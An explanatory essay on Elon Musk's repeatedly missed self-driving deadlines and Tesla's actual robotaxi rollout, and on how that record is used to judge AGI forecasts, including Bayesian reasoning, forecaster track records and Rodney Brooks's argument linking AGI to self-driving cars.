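# "FSD next year": Elon Musk's self-driving promises as a caution about AI timelines

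## Musk's self-driving promises and what Tesla delivered

Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, has been predicting since 2013 that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves, usually with a date attached. Most of those dates went by without the cars doing what Musk had said. Over the years the record turned into a running joke, "FSD next year", after Full Self-Driving (FSD), the name of Tesla's driver-assistance package. On internet forums people now use the joke well beyond cars, above all against confident dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. (Musk makes forecasts about that too.)

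Musk gave his most recent date at Tesla's shareholder meeting near Austin, Texas, on 3 December 2026. He said he was 99% confident that the company's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, Musk was much more cautious. He said that letting every owner steer a stuck car remotely would be dangerous, and that "we have to be careful about the expansion." Ehsan adds that the 99% is Musk's personal forecast, not the company's official guidance.

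### What counts as self-driving

Whether a promise came true often depends on what "self-driving" means. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the human supervises the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a human has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

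FSD is a Level 2 system, although Tesla does not give it a level. American customers buy "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which steers, brakes and follows a route while a human watches the road. Driving is unsupervised when nobody in the car has to watch or be ready to take over, and a robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, usually within a mapped area. Nearly all of Musk's famous promises concern unsupervised driving, but owners have been paying for the supervised kind. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a Chinese newspaper report on the shareholder meeting, gives 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide. In China, Tesla has since dropped the self-driving claim from the name and sells the package as "Tesla Assisted Driving" at the same price of 64,000 yuan.

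Musk's references to "level 4" in 2015 interviews are easy to misread. He meant a car that handles an entire trip alone, which was the top level on the separate scale that the US road-safety regulator used at the time.

### The dates

Musk made his best-known early promise in December 2015, when he said that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) described the goal as a vehicle that could operate in any condition and on any road. Musk wanted it to have fewer accidents than a human driver, and he allowed another year for regulators to approve it, or five or more in some places.

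The interview is odd to reread because Musk explained the difficulty so well. He dismissed George Hotz, a hacker who had built a self-driving car in a garage, by arguing that "demoware is easy; production software is hard." A demonstration has to work only once, while a product has to work in snow and dust on millions of different roads and handle corner cases, the rare situations outside normal conditions. Musk put the number of corner cases at 8 billion and thought thousands of people could deal with them in about two years.

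Two months earlier, at Stanford, Musk had also proposed measuring progress in AI by asking each year whether your predictions are getting closer or further away. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) reported that remark alongside the new two-year forecast. By this measure Tesla was making rapid progress, since Musk had put the technology five or six years away in the autumn of 2014, about three in October 2015, and two by that December.

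The table follows the forecasts from there. It measures the time left to the end of the period that Musk named.

| When Musk spoke | What he promised | Promised date | Time left | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | 3 years | Missed |
| Autumn 2014 | Technology for a fully autonomous car | 2019–2020 | 5–6 years | Missed |
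| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | 2 years | Missed |
| October 2016 | Demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | 14 months | Missed, then missed again in 2018 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | 15–20 months | Missed; the first rides came in 2025 |
| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 | End of 2020 | 6 months | Missed |
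| January 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | 11 months | Missed |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | 7 months | Missed |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | 2025 | 14 months | Missed; Texas followed in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population | End of 2025 | 5 months | Missed |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | 11 months | Eight metropolitan areas so far |
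| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth | 2027 | 13 months | Open |

The forecast wait shrank until 2015 and then stopped shrinking. From late 2016 on, every date in the table was five to twenty months ahead, so full autonomy was always due that year or the next. The promises of December 2015 and December 2026 are about equally broad (any road in any condition, everywhere on Earth), so they can be compared fairly. In the eleven years between them, the promised date moved ten years, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2027. A forecast whose date moves later about as fast as time passes is a receding forecast.

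The table shows Musk's bolder promises, but he did not always say one or two years. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists a December 2017 talk at a machine-learning conference where Musk predicted a system safer than a human driver in three years. That prediction also failed. Musk did keep some promises. In August 2022 he hoped for a wide US release of self-driving software by the end of the year, and that November Tesla opened the FSD beta, its test version, to every North American owner who had bought the package, though drivers still had to supervise it.

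Regulatory delay doesn't explain why Tesla missed Musk's most prominent deadline. Musk often made his promises subject to regulators' approval, but in this case he dated the technical work separately. At Tesla's investor event in April 2019, Dennin reports, he laid out three steps. The cars would be "feature-complete" by the end of that year. By the second quarter of 2020, Tesla itself would be confident that people need not touch the wheel or look out of the window. The first regulators would give their approval by the end of 2020. Tesla missed the second step, which did not depend on regulators, by years.

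### How the promise changed

What Musk promised changed about as much as the date did. In October 2016 he said that every car Tesla was now building had Level 5 capability, with software validation and regulatory approval still to come, according to Fortune (2016). To prove it, a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, drop off its passenger and go park itself, "without the need for a single touch", in the words that Inverse recorded. One such drive would show far less than autonomy on any road, since a company can prepare for a single route, but even this demonstration was delayed. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car* attributed the delay to code that was not ready for all Tesla cars, and gave the first half of 2018 as the new date.

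By 2019 Musk was talking about "feature-complete" self-driving instead of the demonstration. He meant that the car could attempt every part of a trip, though perhaps not reliably enough for anyone to look away. A company can be close to that goal and still have most of the work on unsupervised driving ahead of it. Musk made a similar promise in July 2020, when he told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla was "very close" to Level 5. Tempo's *Musk* (2020) quotes him as confident of having the "basic functionality" that year.

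In April 2019 Musk made an even larger promise, that Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis on the road" the following year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the number would be zero, and he was right. Putting a million robotaxis on the road is now a milestone in the pay award that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in 2025. According to EVwire, he has a decade to reach it.

From 2024 the promises came with geographic limits: first Texas and California, then Austin, then personal use "in certain geographies". The current target for unsupervised FSD in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027, which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave on the October 2026 earnings call. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, points out that owners would add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, and that the cars would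 drive unsupervised only where that fleet already runs. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, adds that the Model Y goes first and that Tesla has not yet explained earnings or insurance. Even after that date, someone who bought FSD in 2016 to sleep on the way to work would be unable to do so unless home and work were both inside the zone.

### What Tesla delivered

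Since 2024, Tesla has begun running cars with nobody in them. In January 2025, Musk announced that unsupervised FSD would arrive in Austin by June, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Robotaxi service opened there on 22 June, but it was still supervised. A Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat with an emergency stop button, and only invited passengers could book. On 27 June, a day earlier than Musk had promised, a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer's home, with no one aboard by Musk's account. Tesla then switched the car back to supervised software.

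In January 2026, some of Tesla's cars in Austin began carrying passengers without a monitor. Dallas and Houston followed in April, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. The first Cybercabs took paying riders in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. By 4 December, Texas had 1,958 Tesla robotaxis on its register, 1,224 of them Cybercabs. The register lists cars that have permission to operate, so fewer may be working on a given day.

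The eight driverless service areas total about 1,600 square miles, including 690 in Austin and 24 in Tampa. Lambert found in October that the cars mostly kept to slower roads and off highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, which is bigger than any of the driverless zones, every car still has a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to give California the data the state requires for anything above Level 2. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week by then.

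The mileage figures are harder to reconcile. A count from October gives 3.3 million unsupervised miles, while 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), citing Tesla's own safety report, gives 10 million driverless miles by December. The fleet grew fast that autumn, but a tripling within two months is steep enough that the two counts may not cover the same thing. According to the same safety report, the service caused no injuries, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026. An Electrek estimate from January 2026, before most of the driverless miles, was much worse, at one crash per 55,000 miles, against perhaps one per 200,000 for American drivers once unreported crashes are included. Electrek counted crashes of every kind, whereas Tesla's list counts only the serious ones, so both could be true. Neither shows that the cars are safer than people, which was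 Musk's own condition in 2015.

### Promises that fall due this month

Several of Musk's and Tesla's promises are due by the end of 2026, less than four weeks from now. They stand as follows.

- On the January 2026 earnings call, management expected fully autonomous service in dozens of US cities by the end of the year if regulators allowed it, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Tesla is in eight metropolitan areas. Musk's own version was a quarter to half of the United States. Even if one counts every resident of those eight areas, including the many who live outside the service zones, the total is roughly a tenth of the population.
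- In April 2025 Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. The Texas fleet is about 2,000 cars, and customers' cars are not due to join before next spring.
- In July 2025 he said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026. Tesla has already moved this one to 2027.
- Cybercab production was to begin in 2026, and it did, slowly at first. This promise Tesla kept.
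- Private buyers were to get Cybercabs by the end of the year. "We're trying to get to customers" by then, Tesla's Lars Moravy said in October, in the wording that Hogan, in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, gives. At the December meeting Musk spoke of selling "a few" this month and more in 2027, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports. A few would be enough to keep the promise as Moravy put it.
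- In January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve FSD in February. He now hopes for both in December, according to 刘. Nine EU countries had approved it by the third quarter, so Europe is partly done. All of this concerns the supervised version.

When Musk's promises failed in 2017 and 2020, Tesla had no driverless service. It now has one, but it is much smaller than Musk said it would be. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) made a similar comparison in June, starting from the promise to cover half the US population.

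### "Elon time", the wolf and the court

People who follow Musk's companies call the gap between his dates and the actual ones "Elon time". It isn't clear who coined the phrase, which SpaceX fans use about rockets and Tesla owners use about cars. "Two weeks" is a similar joke about shorter waits. It most likely comes from 2021, when Musk kept saying the next release of the FSD beta was a week or two away while owners who had paid for the package waited for access. Tesla had released the beta to a small group in October 2020, and it took more than two years to reach everyone who had bought the package.

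Musk knows that people joke about his missed predictions. "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," he said in July 2023, just after predicting that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of that year. On the January 2025 call where he promised the Austin launch, he volunteered that people called him the boy who cried wolf, and insisted that this time there was a wolf. He had been more defiant in 2019. "Sometimes I'm not on time," Dennin quotes him as telling investors, "But I get it done."

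In February 2023, investors sued Tesla in California, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by making misleading statements about when the cars would be autonomous. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague to count as a factual claim. The judge left the investors free to file again and did not find that the forecasts had been reasonable. "Puffery" seems a fair description of "very close", but it fits less well with a forecast of a million cars by the end of next year.

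## How the joke is used against forecasts of AGI

In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A user called bayarearefugee responded in a thread about it on the programmers' forum Hacker News (Tenoke, *AI 2027*, 2025), predicting AGI "5 years after full self driving which itself is 1 year out" and adding that full self-driving had been one year out for the past ten years. The joke implies that AGI will likewise always be six years away.

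The joke got two direct replies, "Well said!" and another joke about getting into peak shape six months from now, and neither disputed it. The substantive argument was elsewhere in the thread. A user called boringg compared AGI to fusion power, which people with vested interests have been promising for decades. Another, mitthrowaway2, asked the sceptics to name an intellectual task that AI would still be unable to do in 2027. Answers included writing a compelling novel and teaching. Unlike the joke, a dated test of this kind can show its proposer to be wrong. abecedarius recalled writing one three and a half years earlier, meant for five years ahead. AI had passed it around the start of 2025, almost two years early, and nearly everyone else in that older thread had expected less.

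A more serious version of the joke appeared that same spring on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Under an article arguing for AGI by 2030, one commenter compared Musk's decade of "next year" with the forecasts of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had said two to three years in August 2023, and the commenter understood him to be saying the same thing twenty months later. The commenter suspected technology executives of keeping the breakthrough always the same number of years away. The article's author replied that Amodei had been talking about two different things.

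*What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) compared AI with the whole self-driving industry instead of with Musk alone. Lee, a technology journalist, wrote that January that the mood in AI felt a lot like the mood in self-driving in 2018. He started with his own mistake. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans for a driverless fleet. Lee was excited, having covered the field closely for a year because he believed it was about to become a large business. Waymo never bought anything like that many. By December the excitement had collapsed, and *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018* (Lee, 2018) described the collapse using the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations climb to a peak, fall into a trough and only later settle near the truth.

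Lee's comparison is harder to dismiss than the joke about Musk, because it doesn't depend on one man's habits. Waymo had cars that worked, and a careful reporter still expected them too soon. But in Gartner's model, people also become too pessimistic during the trough, and some did. One sceptic on the EA Forum pointed to the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and warned that Waymo might shut down just as abruptly, but Waymo has since grown a great deal.

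### What a repeated "next year" is worth

Someone who makes the joke may mean only that Musk's dates are worthless. They may also mean that executives in general profit from predicting near dates, so their forecasts deserve less weight. Or they may mean that the date of AGI itself will keep slipping, which is a much bolder claim. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is easy to move from the modest one to the bold one without noticing.

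A small calculation shows how far the modest claim goes. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance of AGI next year, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then somebody announces that AGI will arrive next year. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of the announcement if it is true ÷ chance of the announcement if it is false).

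If a speaker says "next year" every year regardless of the truth, the announcement is equally likely whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your 10% estimate stays at 10%. If a speaker is four times as likely to say it when it is true, the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. An executive concerned about the share price might fall in between. If the chance of the announcement is 90% when it is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio is 1.5 and your estimate rises to about 14%.

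The joke can bring a listener who had gone up to 31% on Musk's word back to 10%, but it gives them no reason to go lower. They would have one only if Musk were *less* likely to say "next year" when it is true than when it is false, and he says it every year regardless. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf does come in the end, so the villagers needed another way to watch for it.

The charge about motive works in much the same way. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk's misses always fall on the side that lifts his share price, and complains that most technology reporters pass the predictions on without checking his record. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, says he has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and had no answer. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions*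 (2026) makes a similar point about timing. When Musk declared in March 2026 that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, its car sales were falling for a second year. (Electrek also has him wrong about AI "every single time", which goes too far, since some of his dates have not come yet.)

A forecaster's motive is a good reason to look for a more reliable source, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. People may also be tempted to question motives only when they dislike a statement. In the EA Forum debate, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI's own projections of roughly $100 billion to $120 billion in revenue for 2029 look small for a company expecting AGI before then. The article's author suggested that OpenAI might have kept the figure low because investors would not believe a higher one. Another commenter asked whether this meant OpenAI tells the truth when it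 says AGI is near and lies when it says otherwise. That was a fair question, and it also applies to sceptics who believe executives only when they sound cautious.

### Whether AGI dates recede

The bold claim, that AGI keeps moving away, is one about records, and Musk's own record on AI is the natural place to start.

| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | Date he gave | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
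| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | 2030–2040 | 13–23 years |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| December 2025 | Reach AGI | 2026 | About a year |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | 11–23 months |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 | 15–27 months |
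| November 2026 | Superintelligence "has arrived" | Now | None |

People have read this series of forecasts in opposite ways. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) describes a timeline that "keeps shrinking", whereas Marcus describes one that Musk quietly pushes back. Each is right about a different period. Between 2017 and 2024, Musk brought the date forward by at least five years, and Fortune (2024) reported his forecast that AI would be smarter than humans by the following year. Since then the date has slipped by about a year each year, as his self-driving forecasts had before, and Gizmodo noticed when it moved from 2025 to 2026.

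In April 2024 Musk also guessed that AI would exceed all humans together in five years. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports that in July 2026 his estimate was still five years. If he meant all humans together both times, his predicted date slipped by the full 27 months between the two predictions.

On 2 September Marcus predicted that Musk would be back in "two years (or two weeks)" with nearly the same forecast, and Musk was back in about three weeks. The next development had no parallel in the self-driving series. On 20 November Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Two days later Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," a message reproduced in GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence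 in het StamCafé* (2026). 凤凰网's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026) reports that he called the proof another stunning achievement of superintelligence.

Whether this counts as a forecast come true depends on the forecast. A proof of the most famous problem in mathematics is superhuman work in one field, but in September Musk had promised superhuman work in every field. His deadline, the end of 2027 or 2028, has not yet passed. Superintelligence is also harder to verify than self-driving. Anyone can see whether there is a driver in the front seat, but "superintelligence" is defined loosely enough for a forecaster to announce its arrival when it suits him.

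Amodei's record looks less like Musk's than the EA Forum commenter thought. In August 2023 he said that in two or three years a model could seem, even after an hour's conversation, like a "generally well educated human". By August 2026 it would have been hard to argue that this had not happened. In February 2025 he predicted something far more demanding, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The commenter objected that a well-educated human and a highly intelligent person are more or less the same thing and that Amodei had never explained the difference. Somebody else replied that talking like a clever person is a long way from doing new scientific research. That seems right, and it makes the comparison with Musk much weaker. In January 2026 Amodei put the more demanding kind of AI as little as one to two years away, which is early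 2027 to early 2028, so his date had hardly moved in eleven months.

Some forecasters have kept the same date for more than a decade. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, predicted in a 1999 book that human-level AI would arrive by 2029, and he still said 2029 in 2024. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test measures whether judges can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Shane Legg's central estimate in 2009 was 2028, with a likely range of 2018 to 2036, and in 2023 he still gave even odds by 2028. He settled on that date before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, which is a problem for the argument that forecasters predict early dates because they have a company to promote.

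Although keeping to a date for decades may only show that someone is stubborn, Kurzweil's wait has shrunk from thirty years to three, which couldn't happen if his forecast kept receding. Kurzweil and Legg weren't the only ones to name dates around 2030. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave AI less than a 50% chance by 2033, and in 2011 the computer scientist Rich Sutton estimated around 2030. People who say that AGI has "always been ten years away" are misremembering what these forecasters said.

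Some forecasts of AGI have moved earlier, whereas Musk's dates for robotaxis kept moving later. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the expected wait for AGI fell from about fifty years in 2020 to about five in early 2025. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The exact years should be treated with caution, because the 2023 survey gave 2116 when the question was about automating every *occupation*, which sounds like much the same thing. Forecasters who read the same news can also all get carried away together.

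### Early and late errors

The sceptics' best historical evidence is older than Tesla and shows predicted dates receding across the whole field of AI, as Musk's have for self-driving. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), a study of 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI, found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Expert forecasts looked much like those of amateurs and those that had already failed.

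Since about 2021, though, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected the best model in June 2022 to get about 13% right, and it got 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on mostly political questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI specialists in the same tournament gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same superforecasters gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2081, but that date deserves less weight because they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics so badly.

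The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years: "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." Their forecast was about nine years too late. If someone had predicted in 2025 that a proof would come "next year", the joke would have been an easy reply, and whoever made it would have been wrong.

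These late errors all involved tasks whose answers somebody could check, by marking an exam or running a proof through a computer. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including AI research. Forecasts of how quickly people will put AI to use may make the more familiar error of being too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By September, six months later, AI was not writing 90% of code across the software industry as a whole. In October he said that it was doing so inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, which is a much smaller claim.

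## Rodney Brooks's argument that AGI cannot come before self-driving cars

Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a May 2019 post, that self-driving cars are a reason to expect AGI late. He had directed MIT's AI laboratory and founded a company that has since put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The post opens with Musk's promise of a million robotaxis, but the argument doesn't depend on Musk. An AGI would have human-level abilities, and people can drive, so an AGI ought to be able to drive too. A self-driving car needs much less than human-level intelligence. The date you expect self-driving cars is therefore the earliest date you should expect AGI.

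Brooks turned for that date to Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo and was now running the self-driving start-up Aurora. Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he was talking about "30 to 50 years", which meant 2049 to 2069.

Brooks told one commenter that AGI is a strict superset of driving, meaning that it includes driving and more besides. If T stands for the year in which machines first master a skill, then

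T(AGI) = the latest of T(driving), T(mathematics), T(nursing) and so on, so T(AGI) ≥ T(driving).

The argument holds whether driving is easy or hard, but it doesn't establish how long after self-driving cars AGI would come. For that, Brooks relied on a separate claim, that driving is "a very low bound". He needed this claim to call a group of experts "wildly optimistic" for their average AGI date of 2099, because that date is thirty years after the end of Urmson's range and so doesn't contradict the argument alone. The argument does contradict Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI in five to ten years. Brooks's own date was 2300, which he said he chose to show "the absolute inanity of predicting dates" for such things.

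### The prediction of zero, and the scorecards since

Brooks predicted that there would be no Tesla robotaxis on 31 December 2020. To count as one, a car had to operate without a human safety driver, take paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, said he would eat any that existed, and Brooks said he would join him.

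In 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight, and he promised to mark them every January until 2050. When he marked himself right in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) refused to accept the pandemic as an excuse for anyone's missed forecast, because forecasts come out too early when people underestimate the unexpected. By January 2025 he was counting the eleventh year in a row in which Musk had promised the same milestone for the next year. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks advised readers to remember that history when they read that language models are about to take jobs en masse.

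In his latest scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that nobody claims to have reached Level 5. He keeps a list of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and he counted none as fulfilled.

Brooks doesn't count Waymo's cars as truly driverless, because remote staff help them when they get stuck. The cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they got through more than 7,000 dead lights, but so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind and the waiting cars blocked intersections.

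Much of Brooks's score depends on this definition. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off at arbitrary places in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" and came eight years early, but he won't mark himself wrong while humans are in the loop. That is a fair check on what the companies had promised, though the distinction may seem minor to a passenger alone in the car. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he relaxed the rule for a different forecast, that fifty big American cities would not have such services before 2028. He now counts remotely assisted cars and still expects to be right.

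Brooks has recently been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company's taxis without a steering wheel were years away from any realistic deployment, but by September they were carrying paying passengers in Austin. He was also a worse judge of language models than of cars. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the "overhyped stupidities" of AI. He did predict in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023 and would grow out of already published work, though he says he had no idea it would be language models.

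### What Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to

A commenter on the 2019 post looked up Urmson's other interviews. In one from that April, Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In another, he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles on the road within five years. Brooks accused the commenter of "mining words". He replied that the early deployments would be limited to certain places, and that his own argument was about Level 5, which Urmson clearly thought was 30 to 50 years away.

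None of the passages the commenter quoted mentions Level 5, and neither does the sentence Brooks had quoted from an article in The Ringer, which is about how slowly driverless cars will join the traffic. The commenter seems to have read Urmson correctly. Urmson was right about the small deployments, since Waymo opened its driverless service in a Phoenix suburb to the public in October 2020. He was wrong about the tens of thousands. An estimate Brooks cites for August 2025 adds up to 1,836 Waymo cars in five cities.

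This seriously weakens the argument, because most of a phase-in happens after machines can drive. Factories have to build the cars, people have to replace their old ones, and companies have to expand city by city. An AGI would need to be able to drive, but it wouldn't need to have replaced the world's cars. If machines learned to drive anywhere in 2030 and the last human driver stopped in 2069, Urmson's forecast would be right, but AGI could still come as early as 2030.

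Brooks could answer that the ability itself is decades away. He told another commenter that even Urmson was being optimistic about true Level 5, and that autonomy within Urmson's time frame would come only where people had modified the roads. He may be right, but the date would then rest on his own judgement instead of an estimate from Urmson, who builds the cars.

Using any such date as a limit on AGI is also somewhat circular. A forecast for Level 5 normally assumes that human engineers will do the work at roughly the usual pace. If AI took over much of that research, Level 5 would probably arrive sooner, perhaps in the same year as AGI, and AGI would still not have come before self-driving cars. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can agree with Brooks that an AGI must be able to drive and conclude that cars will be able to drive anywhere by 2035. Brooks infers late AGI from late cars, but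 his premise gives no reason to start from the forecast for cars rather than the one for AGI.

### Whether an AGI has to be able to drive

Another reader asked Brooks whether an AGI could drive at all, since driving seems closer to a reflex than to reasoning. Brooks answered that a system unable to do what people can be taught to do is less general than a person, and so isn't AGI.

Brooks's argument holds for his definition of AGI, but many forecasts use a narrower one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, so a system that can't drive could qualify. Musk's forecast for the end of 2027 is about anything digital, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" is in a datacenter. Brooks can decline to call such a system AGI, but that wouldn't delay its arrival or make it matter less to people who work at a desk.

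Running driverless cars also involves some desk work. Waymo's remote helpers sit at screens, study the camera images and tell a stuck car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. An AI that could do every desk job could replace them, which would remove Brooks's main reason for not counting Waymo as self-driving. The cars still wouldn't be Level 5, because they would have to handle every road and every kind of weather, and a remote helper, human or AI, is too slow for an emergency. But AGI and self-driving cars could arrive closer together than a definition of AGI limited to computer work suggests.

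### Why driving need not come early

In December 2023 a poster on the EA Forum asked why Level 5 self-driving cars didn't exist yet if AGI was imminent. People could already hail a robotaxi in that Phoenix suburb, but it wasn't Level 5. The poster thought driving was narrow enough for a system far less capable than an AGI, and so expected AI to master it fairly early in its progress from video games to everything else. If AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, the poster reasoned, Level 5 should already have arrived.

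This goes further than Brooks's inequality, which allows driving to be the last skill before AGI. One person replied that 2035 was twelve years away, and that twelve years earlier, in December 2011, neural networks were a minor part of AI research. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom, did not exist yet, and neither did the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The writer argued that another twelve years would be long enough for a new subfield to grow from almost nothing, which was a reason not to rule out AGI by 2035 but explicitly not a reason to expect it. Another person doubted that self-driving cars should change anyone's mind much, because people familiar with generative AI already knew it was unreliable.

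The twelve-year reply gets weaker as time passes. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2029 now leaves machines only three years to learn to drive anywhere and to do everything else they can't yet do, while a forecast of 2035 still leaves nine.

The main objection to the order the asker expects is Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy, such as seeing and moving, can be harder for machines than skills people find hard, such as mathematics. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in a 1988 book and explained it by evolution. Our ancestors evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, so we do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we are bad enough at it to notice the effort. On this view, we can infer very little about how hard driving is for a machine from the fact that most teenagers can learn it.

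One of Brooks's readers gave the example of a new driver who sees children playing football on a lawn. When a ball rolls into the road, the driver brakes, because a child may run after it. In winter, the same children are building snowmen and a snowball of the same size rolls out, but the driver keeps going and squashes it. Steering and braking are simple, and the hard part is knowing what is going on. Brooks has made Moravec's point himself, about robots finding their way around a cluttered house: "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots." That point is hard to reconcile with his confidence that driving is a very *low* bound.

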